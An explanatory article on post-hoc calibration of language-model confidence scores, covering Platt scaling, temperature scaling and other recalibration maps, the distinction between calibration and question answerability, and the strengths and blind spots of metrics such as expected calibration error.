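# Post-hoc probability calibration of language models and what it leaves unknown about whether a question can be answered

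## Confidence, calibration and questions that cannot be answered

Post-hoc probability calibration is a family of statistical methods for correcting the confidence scores of a trained prediction model. A large language model can give an answer a score between 0 and 1, meant to express how likely the answer is to be correct. These scores are often inaccurate. For example, a model may be right on only 70% of the answers it scores at 0.9. Post-hoc calibration uses questions with known answers to adjust the scores, without changing the model, so that answers scored at 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. The best-known method is Platt scaling, which adjusts the scores with a logistic curve.

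Researchers first built post-hoc calibration methods for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as spam and not spam. Every email belongs in one class or the other. But language models often answer questions that rest on a mistake, leave out a fact the answer depends on, or have no known answer.

### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. This score, called a *logit*, can be any real number. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to 1.

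P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through an example with the vocabulary reduced to four words. The text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the candidates "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Their exponentials are roughly 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61. Dividing each by their sum, about 7.5, gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all four logits would not change them.

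The word "logit" has a second meaning, common in work on calibration. The logit of a single probability p is log(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, 0.8 has a logit of about 1.39, and 0.99 has a logit of about 4.60. The two meanings agree when there are only two options, because the difference between the options' raw scores then equals the log-odds of one against the other.

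To answer a question, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a likely first token, and "Darwin" is a likely token after it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "Charles" had probability 0.8 and "Darwin" then had 0.95, "Charles Darwin" would have probability 0.76.

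That 0.76 is the probability that the model produces those two tokens in that order, not the probability that Darwin wrote the book. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give several reasons why the two can differ in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. "Darwin", "Charles Darwin" and "It was Charles Darwin" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them. Adding up every acceptable phrasing is infeasible because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. Training on human preferences, which most chatbots go through, also skews the token probabilities, as do the settings that control how the program picks tokens. For example, halving the temperature, a number by which the program divides all logits before the softmax, raises the probability of "all" in the four-word example from 0.44 to 0.59, although the network produces the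 same logits. Length also affects the result, since ten tokens at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.35 whether or not the answer is sound.

### A score for a whole answer

A *confidence score* is a number attached to a particular answer and meant to say how likely that answer is to be correct. Hu and colleagues write it as s(x, a), where x is the question and a the answer, and define its target with a correctness indicator C(x, a), which equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not:

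s(x, a) ≈ P(C(x, a) = 1 | x, a)

A confidence score can be computed from the token probabilities, for instance by averaging their logarithms so that long answers are not scored lower just for their length. It can also be obtained by asking the model to state a percentage, by sampling several answers and counting how many agree, or by training a separate program to predict errors. None of these scores is guaranteed to equal the probability that the answer is correct.

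Confidence in this sense differs from *uncertainty*, though people use the words loosely. Uncertainty, as Hu and colleagues define it, describes how widely the model's probability spreads over all possible answers to a question. If ten samples from a model yield seven different names, uncertainty is high whichever name the system prints, while the confidence score applies only to the printed name.

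### What it means for a score to be calibrated

A weather forecaster who announces a chance of rain every morning is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when she says 30%, on 60% of the days when she says 60%, and so on for every probability she gives. Calibration is a property of groups of forecasts, so a single wet day after a forecast of 30% doesn't show that she is miscalibrated.

The definition for confidence scores has the same form. A score is perfectly calibrated if

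P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) illustrate calibration with a hundred predictions made at confidence 0.8, of which eighty should be correct. They add that nobody can verify this condition exactly, because confidence varies continuously and data are finite. In practice, one has to group answers with similar scores and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

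A calibrated model should still be wrong on 30% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.7. Its scores may also fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Another forecaster, who says 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry one, is badly calibrated even though her forecasts separate the two perfectly.

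The probability in the definition is also taken over some population of questions. A score that matches accuracy on general-knowledge quizzes may be far off on medical exams, because the mix of easy and hard questions that receive each score is different.

### Refitting the score after training

Overconfidence in modern networks gave researchers a reason to care about calibration. Guo and colleagues compared an older five-layer image classifier with a newer one that had 110 layers. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Such comparisons are hard to find for language models. Hu and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of major releases after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration metric in any of them.

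Post-hoc calibration adjusts a model's confidence scores after training. An engineer fits a *recalibration map*, a function h that turns each raw score s into a new score s′ = h(s). The network's parameters and answers don't change. For example, if the answer "Charles Darwin" had a raw score of 0.9, recalibration might lower the score to 0.7, but the answer would still be "Charles Darwin".

That 0.7 comes from data. Suppose the engineer runs the model on a thousand fresh questions and marks every answer right or wrong. Two hundred of the answers have raw scores near 0.9, and 140 of those are right, so the map should send 0.9 to about 0.7. Another hundred have scores near 0.5, and 45 of those are right, so the map should send 0.5 to about 0.45. The methods differ mainly in the shape they allow the map to take between and beyond such points.

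The marked questions form the *held-out calibration set*, which the engineer keeps out of training. A network tends to do better on its training examples than on new ones because it has already adjusted to them, so a map fitted to those examples would give probabilities that are too high. Guo and colleagues also explicitly assume that the calibration questions and the questions the system will later face come from the same distribution, and the rest of the method depends on this assumption. Someone must also be able to mark each answer right or wrong, which presupposes that a right answer exists.

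### Three outcomes of answering

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, sorts what can happen when a model is given a question into three cases:

- The question is answerable and the model's answer is correct: "Charles Darwin" for the author of *The Origin of Species*.
- The question is answerable and the model's answer is wrong: "Alfred Russel Wallace" for the same question.
- The question is unanswerable, and then any answer that accepts it at face value is a failure.

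A system can also *abstain*, or decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for this behaviour, counts any response that holds back from answering directly as abstention, including "I don't know" and replies that explain what is wrong with the question. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes five outcomes. If a question deserves an answer, the system can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or abstain. If a question calls for abstention, the system can only answer incorrectly or abstain, because no correct answer is available.

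Evaluations often count both wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions as "incorrect", but the two need different corrections. If a model wrongly answers "Wallace", the right name would correct the error, but if it gives a year for an event that never happened, no other year would be correct.

The survey's notation keeps the two matters apart as well. It writes confidence as c(x, y), a function of the question and the response, and answerability as a(x), a function of the question alone. An *answerability score* is an estimate of the latter, and a system could in principle compute it before producing a word of its answer. (The survey has a further function for requests that a model should turn down on ethical or safety grounds. Those refusals are a different subject.)

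### Four ways for a question to have no answer

One test question in *AbstentionBench* asks when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, a novel by Mark Twain. The question contains a *false presupposition*, or untrue assumption, and the useful reply is to point that out. OLMo 7B, a small open model, instead answered that Orwell began the novel in 1938 and finished it in 1939.

Other questions are sound but lack the *context* needed to answer them. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and its owner asks how much to give. The dose is 5 mg multiplied by the dog's weight in kilograms, which the owner has not mentioned.

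A question can also be *underspecified*, so that what the asker means is unclear. "When is the last time we missed the ncaa tournament?" has a definite answer for each American college team, but the question doesn't indicate which team "we" refers to, so a good response is to ask which team the asker means.

Finally, some questions, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics, have answers that are *unknown to anyone*. More detail from the asker would not help, which is how Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish these questions from those that only lack context.

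These borders are partly a matter of convention. *AbstentionBench* classifies a maths problem with a needed number removed as lacking context, whereas *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) classifies such problems as missing information from the question itself. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) puts formal impossibilities, such as dividing by zero, in a separate class because the rules alone show that no answer is admissible. Benchmarks add further categories, such as questions of taste and questions whose answer has changed since the model was trained.

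### Three senses of "answerable"

Much confusion comes from using one word for three properties that a question may have.

In one sense, a question is answerable if a true answer exists. Wagner uses the word this way for SelfAware, a set of test questions labeled by whether a determinate answer exists, regardless of a given model's abilities. In practice, people must also have found the answer and agree on it. An unsolved problem in mathematics may well have a true answer, but no one can mark a response to it right or wrong, so test-makers class it as unanswerable.

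In another sense, a question is answerable if *the supplied text contains the answer*. In one item from *AbstentionBench*, the model is asked what the University of Chicago holds every February and told to use only a passage about the university's yearly events. The passage describes a festival in January and a scavenger hunt in May. The university may well hold something in February, and a model may even have read about it in training, but the right response is that the passage does not contain the answer.

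The remaining sense is that *this model knows it*, meaning that it can produce the correct answer. A model's *knowledge boundary* separates what it can answer correctly from what it cannot. According to the survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a piece of knowledge lies within a model's parameters if at least one phrasing of the question gives the correct answer a probability above some threshold. It lies within the narrower boundary that testers can observe if every phrasing they try does so. If a piece of knowledge meets only the first condition, the model produces it under some wordings of the question but not others.

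Many questions have true answers that a model does not know. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested models on obscure facts in several languages and found that each model did not know between 67% and 93% of them in each language. Questions about these facts are answerable in the sense that a true answer exists, but a model that guesses at them will mostly be wrong. Tests with only two labels cannot separate such questions from those the model can answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that *AbstentionBench* divides questions into answerable and unanswerable, so a very hard maths problem counts as answerable even for a model that cannot solve it. If the model says it cannot solve the problem, the benchmark records a needless abstention.

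*Answerability* is best reserved for the first two properties, which depend on the facts or the supplied text, and *knowledge boundary* for what depends on the model.

Post-hoc calibration can produce confidence scores that match how often answers with those scores are right, but a system may need a different signal to detect that a question has no correct answer.

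## How Platt scaling and related maps correct a score

Platt scaling was first developed for the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that was popular around 2000. An SVM learns a boundary between two classes, such as spam and not spam. It gives an email a positive score on one side of the boundary and a negative score on the other, and the score's magnitude grows with distance from the boundary. A score of 2.3 may put an email well inside the spam region, but it is not a probability, and an SVM is not trained to make its scores correspond to probabilities.

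In *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, Platt (1999) trained an SVM in the usual way and then fitted a curve that converts its scores into probabilities. A similar model trained to output probabilities directly would lose a practical advantage of the SVM, whose predictions depend on only some of the training examples. On three data sets, the SVM with the added curve gave probabilities about as good as those of the directly trained model.

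### The logistic curve

The curve is the *sigmoid*, or logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It rises in an S shape from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at x = 0. Platt scaling applies it to a stretched and shifted score:

q = σ(a·z + b)

Here z is the raw score, a is the slope, b is the intercept and q is the recalibrated probability. (Many texts follow Platt in writing the function as 1/(1 + exp(Az + B)), where A and B are simply −a and −b.)

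According to lecture slides on *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, Platt chose the sigmoid after looking at the scores of each class separately and finding that their frequencies seemed to fall off exponentially. If both classes behave this way, Bayes' rule gives a sigmoid for the probability of belonging to one class rather than the other. An older method fitted a bell curve to the scores of each class. When the two curves have different widths, the estimated probability can fall as the score rises, which makes little sense if the score is supposed to measure, for example, how spam-like an email is.

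Rearranging the sigmoid formula gives log(q/(1−q)) = a·z + b, so Platt scaling is correct exactly when the true log-odds are a linear function of the score.

### A worked example

For a language model, the two classes are "this answer is right" and "this answer is wrong". A natural choice for z is the logit of the model's confidence, which turns a number between 0 and 1 into one that can take any real value, like an SVM score.

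Suppose that the fit has produced a = 0.5 and b = −1, and that the model states 99% confidence in an answer. The logit of 0.99 is log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.60. Half of that is 2.30, subtracting 1 leaves 1.30, and σ(1.30) is 0.79. Other scores go through the same steps:

| Stated confidence | Logit z | 0.5·z − 1 | Recalibrated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
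| 0.80 | 1.39 | −0.31 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |

The effect of each parameter is easier to see in odds. A confidence of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. The slope of 0.5 takes the square root of the odds, giving about 10 to 1, and the intercept multiplies the result by e⁻¹, or 0.37, giving 3.7 to 1. A slope below 1 pulls scores toward 0.5, and a negative intercept lowers every score. For an underconfident model, the fit would give a slope above 1 or a positive intercept. Any positive slope keeps the scores in their original order.

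The map lowers the probability of an answer from 0.80 to 0.42. The model still gives that answer, even though it is more likely wrong than right.

The sigmoid can also take the confidence itself as input instead of its logit, but this works less well. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves every score unchanged when the input is a logit, but no slope and intercept do that for raw probabilities, so the map distorts even scores that were already correct. In *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of these methods, Platt scaling did little for an overconfident classifier when given raw probabilities. The survey recommends transforming them first, for example with the logit.

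*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) compares Platt scaling on raw probabilities and on logits when the distortion is known. Analysts who study rare events sometimes discard most of the common cases before training, which multiplies the odds in every prediction by the same factor. This shifts every logit by the same amount, which an intercept can undo. In a simulation where about 0.22% of cases were positive, Platt scaling on raw probabilities gave the most likely cases estimates that were far too low, even with a million calibration examples. Platt scaling on logits ranked second, behind an exact analytical correction.

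### Fitting the slope and the intercept

The engineer chooses a and b to minimise *log loss* on the held-out calibration set. An answer with probability q adds −log q to the loss if it is right and −log(1−q) if it is wrong. A wrong answer therefore adds 4.61 at a probability of 0.99 but only 1.56 at 0.79. Suppose that 79 of every 100 answers stated at 0.99 are right. Their average loss is 0.98 if their score stays at 0.99. Lowering the score to 0.79 reduces the average loss to 0.51, the lowest that any single probability can achieve.

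At the minimum, the derivatives of the loss with respect to b and a are both zero:

Σ (tᵢ − qᵢ) = 0 and Σ zᵢ(tᵢ − qᵢ) = 0

The target tᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The equation for b makes the average recalibrated probability equal the accuracy on the calibration set. The equation for a ensures that the remaining errors have no linear trend with the score. Platt scaling guarantees only these two conditions, so the probabilities can still be too high in the middle of the range and too low at the ends.

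Lin, Lin and Weng proved in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (2007) that this loss is convex, so a search for the best a and b cannot get stuck in a false minimum. They also found a bug in Platt's published pseudocode, which computed the loss using the last example's target for every example. Even with the bug fixed, the procedure could fail to reach the minimum. On one data set it averaged 589 numerical overflow errors per fit, while their replacement, a version of Newton's method, had none.

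An SVM's own training examples are especially unsuitable for this fit, because training pushes their scores toward +1 and −1, as *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) points out. One of Platt's solutions was to set aside 30% of the data for the fit. Another was three-fold cross-validation, which uses all the data. It splits the data into three parts, scores each part with a model trained on the other two, and fits the curve to the pooled scores. This requires training the model three times, so a separate calibration set is the realistic option for a large language model.

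### Platt's smoothed targets

Even with new data, the fit can be bad when the calibration set is small. Suppose the set has ten answers, and the six right ones all have higher scores than the four wrong ones. A steeper slope can then always lower the log loss by moving the probabilities of the right answers closer to 1 and those of the wrong ones closer to 0. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the fit approaches a step function that assigns probabilities of 0 or 1 based on just ten examples.

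Platt avoided this by replacing the targets 1 and 0 with slightly softer numbers. If N₊ answers are right and N₋ are wrong, the targets are

t₊ = (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for right answers and t₋ = 1/(N₋ + 2) for wrong ones.

With six right and four wrong answers, the smoothed targets are 0.875 and 0.167. Raising a right answer's probability above 0.875 increases its loss, so the best slope is finite. With 140 right and 60 wrong answers, the targets are 0.993 and 0.016, and the smoothing has little effect.

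*Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) explains that the formula follows from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the labels. If every success rate is considered equally likely at first, then after N successes in N trials, the probability of another success is (N + 1)/(N + 2). The smoothing is still standard and appears, for example, in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field.

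*Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012) tested Platt scaling well outside its original setting, on boosted decision trees, which combine many small decision rules. Across eight two-class problems, the trees' raw scores were rarely close to 0 or 1, and the plot of accuracy against score was S-shaped, so a sigmoid fit well. Platt scaling reduced log loss by about 21% on average. It slightly worsened the predictions of the neural networks of the time, which were already well calibrated.

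The main weakness of Platt scaling is that it can fit only a sigmoid, and in many problems the best curve is far from one. In those problems, as *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* notes, a very large calibration set is partly wasted, because a two-parameter curve cannot take the true shape even though the data could reveal it.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling has only one parameter, the temperature T that divides a model's logits before the softmax. For calibration, an engineer fits T to labelled data, whereas a chatbot's operator sets it by judgment to control how varied the text is. In the earlier four-word example, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.35, and very high temperatures bring the probabilities of all four words close to 0.25.

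For a single confidence score, the formula is q = σ(z/T), which is Platt scaling with slope 1/T and no intercept. At T = 2, it maps confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 to 0.91, 0.81 and 0.67. The worked example has the same slope, so its lower values of 0.79, 0.62 and 0.42 are due entirely to its intercept.

Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular in 2017. They fitted it to image and text classifiers and measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar scores. For a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes, fitting one number cut the error from 16.5% to 1.3%. They knew of no earlier use in calibration, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the method to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same parameter to test whether a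 set of probabilities was calibrated. A fitted 1/T of 1 meant that the probabilities were calibrated, and a value between 0 and 1 meant that they "vary too much".

The temperature T is easy to fit. Mattei and Loureiro show that the log loss is convex in β = 1/T, because its second derivative is an average of variances, which cannot be negative. If the model gets at least one calibration example wrong, the loss has a single minimum, and any standard search finds it quickly.

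If the model gets every calibration example right, the loss has no minimum. Raising β always gives the right options more probability, so the best temperature is zero and every prediction gets a confidence of 1. This can easily happen with a small calibration set, since a model that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of answering 50 questions without an error. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either keeping T at 1 or above, so that the map can never raise the model's confidence, or smoothing the fit much as Platt did.

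*Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) chooses the T at which average confidence equals accuracy on the calibration data, instead of minimizing log loss. On eight pairs of image data sets and networks, this gave nearly the same temperatures as log loss. For one network the values were 1.86 and 1.78, with calibration errors of 2.5% and 3.0%. Clarté and colleagues acknowledge that tuning T cannot calibrate a model at every confidence level.

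### Why temperature never changes the predicted label

Dividing all logits by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest, so the model's prediction stays the same. Guo and colleagues noted this, and in 2026 Mattei and Loureiro proved the converse, that temperature scaling is the only map linear in the logits that never changes the predicted label.

With two options, the model picks option 1 when the difference between the logits, d = z₁ − z₂, is positive. A linear map produces a new difference d′, which is a weighted sum of z₁ and z₂ plus a constant. To keep every prediction, d′ must be positive exactly when d is, and therefore zero exactly when d is zero. The only linear functions that meet this condition have the form d′ = β·d with β above zero, which is temperature scaling. For more options, the proof shows that a linear map that keeps every prediction can only multiply the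 logits by a common factor and add the same amount to each. The added amount does not change the softmax output.

A more flexible map must therefore be nonlinear to keep every prediction. The theorem applies to a model choosing among fixed options, such as the four letters of a multiple-choice question. If the system has already written its answer and the map adjusts only the confidence attached to it, the answer cannot change, so temperature scaling has no such advantage over Platt scaling.

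### The floor at one half

The missing intercept has a cost. Consider a model that states more than 50% confidence in every answer but is right less than half the time. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that no temperature can calibrate it:

1. Every confidence c is above 1/2, so its logit z = log(c/(1−c)) is positive.
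2. Dividing a positive number by a positive T gives a positive number, so z/T is positive.
3. The sigmoid of a positive number is above 1/2, so every rescaled confidence is still above 1/2, however high the temperature.
4. The average rescaled confidence is therefore above 1/2, while the accuracy is below 1/2.

The expected calibration error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, because it adds up the gaps of the separate groups without letting them cancel. Hence, for every T,

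ECE > 1/2 − accuracy

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a confidence score by a positive number, so it cannot move the score across 50%. If a model is always above 50% confidence but only 25% accurate, its calibration error will be at least 0.25 at any temperature. Temperature scaling also cannot calibrate a model that is always below 50% confidence and right more than half the time.

Platt's intercept removes the floor. In the worked example, b = −1 lowered a confidence of 0.80 to 0.42, which no temperature can do. In the extreme case, a slope near 0 and an intercept of log(0.25/0.75), about −1.10, give every answer a probability of about 0.25. The model is then calibrated only in the way that the forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated. Shen observed the floor with Gemma 3 1B, a small model that was right on 25.5% of a set of science questions, so the floor on its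 error was 0.245. The best temperature left an error of 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

The number one half comes from treating confidence as a single score with two outcomes, right and wrong. When the temperature acts on the logits of K options, the top option's probability can fall as far as 1/K, which is 0.25 for a four-way question. (Clarté and colleagues write that average confidence goes to zero at high temperature, but the top option of a softmax can't have less than an equal share.)

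### Maps with a freer shape

*Histogram binning* divides the range of scores into bins, say ten, and replaces each score with the accuracy of the calibration answers in its bin, without assuming a curve. The fitted parameters are the bins' accuracies, and each needs its own data. With 20 answers in a bin and a true accuracy of 70%, the estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and with 200 answers about 3. Guo and colleagues found that binning raised a small five-layer network's calibration error from 4.9% to 6.5%. Binning can also give scores of 0.91 and 0.99 the same value because they share a bin, and give 0.899 and 0.901 very different values because a bin boundary separates them.

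*Isotonic regression* chooses its bins from the data, and its only constraint is that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Among all step functions that meet this constraint, it finds the one with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. It sorts the answers by score and merges neighbours whose outcomes are out of order. Suppose five answers have scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The method merges the answers at 0.6 and 0.7, because the right one has the lower score, and gives both a probability of 0.5. The answer at 0.5 gets 0, and those at 0.8 and 0.9 get 1.

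People usually clip those zeros and ones to just inside the range, because a later answer given probability 1 has infinite log loss if it turns out wrong. Isotonic regression is also prone to overfitting because the number of steps has no fixed limit. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the size of the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 examples and found that Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression below about 2,000. Merging also creates ties. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3. If accuracy actually dips as the score rises, the method can only flatten the dip.

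*Beta calibration* stays close to Platt scaling but has three parameters. For a confidence s it computes

q = σ(a·ln s − b·ln(1−s) + c)

When a equals b, the expression inside the sigmoid is a times the logit of s, plus c, which is Platt scaling on logits. When a and b differ, the map can correct scores near 0 and scores near 1 by different amounts, which suits a model whose low scores are accurate but whose high scores are inflated. The method is called beta calibration because it assumes that the scores within each class follow a beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1. It has only three numbers to fit, so it needs little more data than Platt scaling. It fails when the true curve has several bends, and *Classifier Calibration* recommends binning or isotonic regression in that case.

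### Maps for several options at once

When a model chooses among K fixed options, a map can adjust all K scores together. *Vector scaling* gives each option its own multiplier and intercept. This could correct a model that picks option A too often, which a single temperature cannot do. *Matrix scaling* also lets each option's new logit depend on the other options' old logits. If a model tends to confuse two bird species, a high score for one can then raise the probability of the other. *Dirichlet calibration* applies the same form to the logarithms of the probabilities and extends beta calibration to more than two classes.

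| Map | Fitted numbers | With 4 options | With 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | 2K | 8 | 200 |
| Matrix scaling | K² + K | 20 | 10,100 |
| Dirichlet calibration | K² + K | 20 | 10,100 |

Guo and colleagues had 5,000 calibration images for their 100-class problem, and matrix scaling has about twice that many parameters. For the 110-layer network, matrix scaling raised the calibration error from 16.5% to 25.5%, while vector scaling lowered it to 1.3%, almost the same as temperature scaling. The fitted multipliers in vector scaling were nearly identical across classes, which suggests that those networks were overconfident by about the same factor in every class. On a problem with 1,000 classes, matrix scaling did not converge.

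The failure comes largely from too little data. A penalty on large off-diagonal entries and intercepts, first proposed with Dirichlet calibration, reduces the overfitting, and Mattei and Loureiro report that a carefully penalised matrix can compete with temperature scaling. All three of the larger maps can change the model's predictions, so Mattei and Loureiro recommend temperature scaling for very accurate classifiers. None of the three suits free-form answers, which have no fixed list of options. Each such answer has only one confidence score, so an engineer must use a map with a single input.

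### The score is the only input

Platt scaling, temperature scaling on a single score, binning, isotonic regression and beta calibration each convert one raw score into a probability. Two answers with the same raw score therefore get the same recalibrated probability, whatever the questions were. More calibration data can improve the curve but cannot give the two answers different probabilities.

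Some methods use information about the question as well as the score. *Classifier Calibration* describes one that sorts inputs into regions with a decision tree and fits a separate map in each. Mattei and Loureiro mention networks that compute a new temperature for every input.

Suppose a model is 95% confident that Charles Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species*, and equally confident that George Orwell finished *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* in 1939. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, Platt scaling lowers both probabilities to 62%.

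## What calibration metrics measure and what they miss

After fitting a recalibration map, an engineer needs to check whether the new scores are better than the old ones. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists 82 metrics for this purpose. They measure different things, and useless scores can still do very well on the most popular metric.

### Expected calibration error

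The most popular metric is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an engineer sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 42 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.7. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 24 are right, an accuracy of 0.6. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so

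ECE = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12

On average, confidence and accuracy differ by 12 percentage points. Because the formula uses absolute values, the result doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

A *reliability diagram* does show this. It plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. In the example, the point for the 60 answers lies below the diagonal, at a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7, so the model is overconfident on those answers. Meteorologists were already making tables of this kind in 1920, according to *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024). As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a large gap may come from a handful of answers.

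The *maximum calibration error* is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.2. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average.

### How the bins affect the result

The example was easy because the model used only two scores. Real scores take many values, so someone has to choose the bins, usually 15 of equal width.

Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose 100 answers have a confidence of 0.81 and 91 of them are right, while another 100 have a confidence of 0.89 and 79 are right. Every score is off by 0.10. But if one bin holds all 200 answers, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that, with unlimited data, binning can underestimate the calibration error but never overestimate it. They also applied Platt scaling to an image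 classifier and measured a root-mean-square version of the error with different numbers of bins. With 15 bins it was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem. They hold few answers, so their measured accuracy is unreliable, as with histogram binning. The resulting chance gaps between confidence and measured accuracy don't cancel across bins, so even a perfectly calibrated model usually gets an ECE above 0.

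Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 predictions each time. The standard method of estimating calibration error systematically gave large errors, and this bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. An ECE of 0.03 is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration when measured on 200 questions, but much stronger evidence when measured on 20,000.

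The bias can also lead an engineer to choose the wrong map. For ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues estimated the true calibration error after histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling. The map with the lowest standard ECE also had the lowest estimated true error for only three of the ten classifiers.

Several changes make the estimate more accurate. Putting the same number of answers in every bin reduced the bias in all the binned methods that Roelofs and colleagues tested. A *debiased* estimator subtracts an estimate of how much of each bin's gap is due to chance. Roelofs and colleagues' own method adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. It picked the best map for seven of the ten classifiers.

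Because bins have hard boundaries, tiny changes in confidence can also change the ECE greatly. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and half of the answers are right, so the ECE is 0. If the confidence of every right answer then drops to 0.499 and that of every wrong answer rises to 0.501, the ECE with ten equal bins jumps to 0.501, because the boundary at 0.5 separates the two groups. With 15 equal bins, both groups share a bin and the ECE stays at 0.

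*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes instead to measure how far the scores would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. In this example the distance is at most 0.001. Błasiok and Nakkiran built a practical metric, *SmoothECE*, that approximates this distance. At each confidence level, it averages the difference between outcome and confidence over all the answers, with more weight on answers whose scores are close to that level, so a tiny change in the scores changes the result only slightly. An algorithm sets how quickly the weights fall off, so nobody has to choose a number of bins. On one data set the binned error was 0.161 and SmoothECE was 0.138.

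### A perfect ECE from a useless score

Better estimators don't change what ECE measures. In the first example, 66 of the 100 answers were right. Suppose the system replaces its scores of 0.9 and 0.6 with 0.66 for every answer. Confidence and accuracy are then equal in the only occupied bin, so the ECE falls from 0.12 to 0. Like the forecaster who says 30% every morning, the system is now perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

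Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, compared this trick with real recalibration methods. They took an image classifier with 85% accuracy, measured its accuracy on 10,000 calibration images, and used that accuracy as the confidence of every prediction on 40,000 test images. The ECE was 9.4% for the original scores, 2.6% after temperature scaling and 0.2% with the trick.

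The problem showed up in the log loss, which was 0.57 after temperature scaling and 1.45 with the trick, though part of that increase came from spreading the leftover probability evenly over the other 999 classes. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers, including early studies of language models, that report only accuracy and calibration error, from which readers can't detect a constant score.

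### The Brier score and log loss

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between each score sᵢ and its outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

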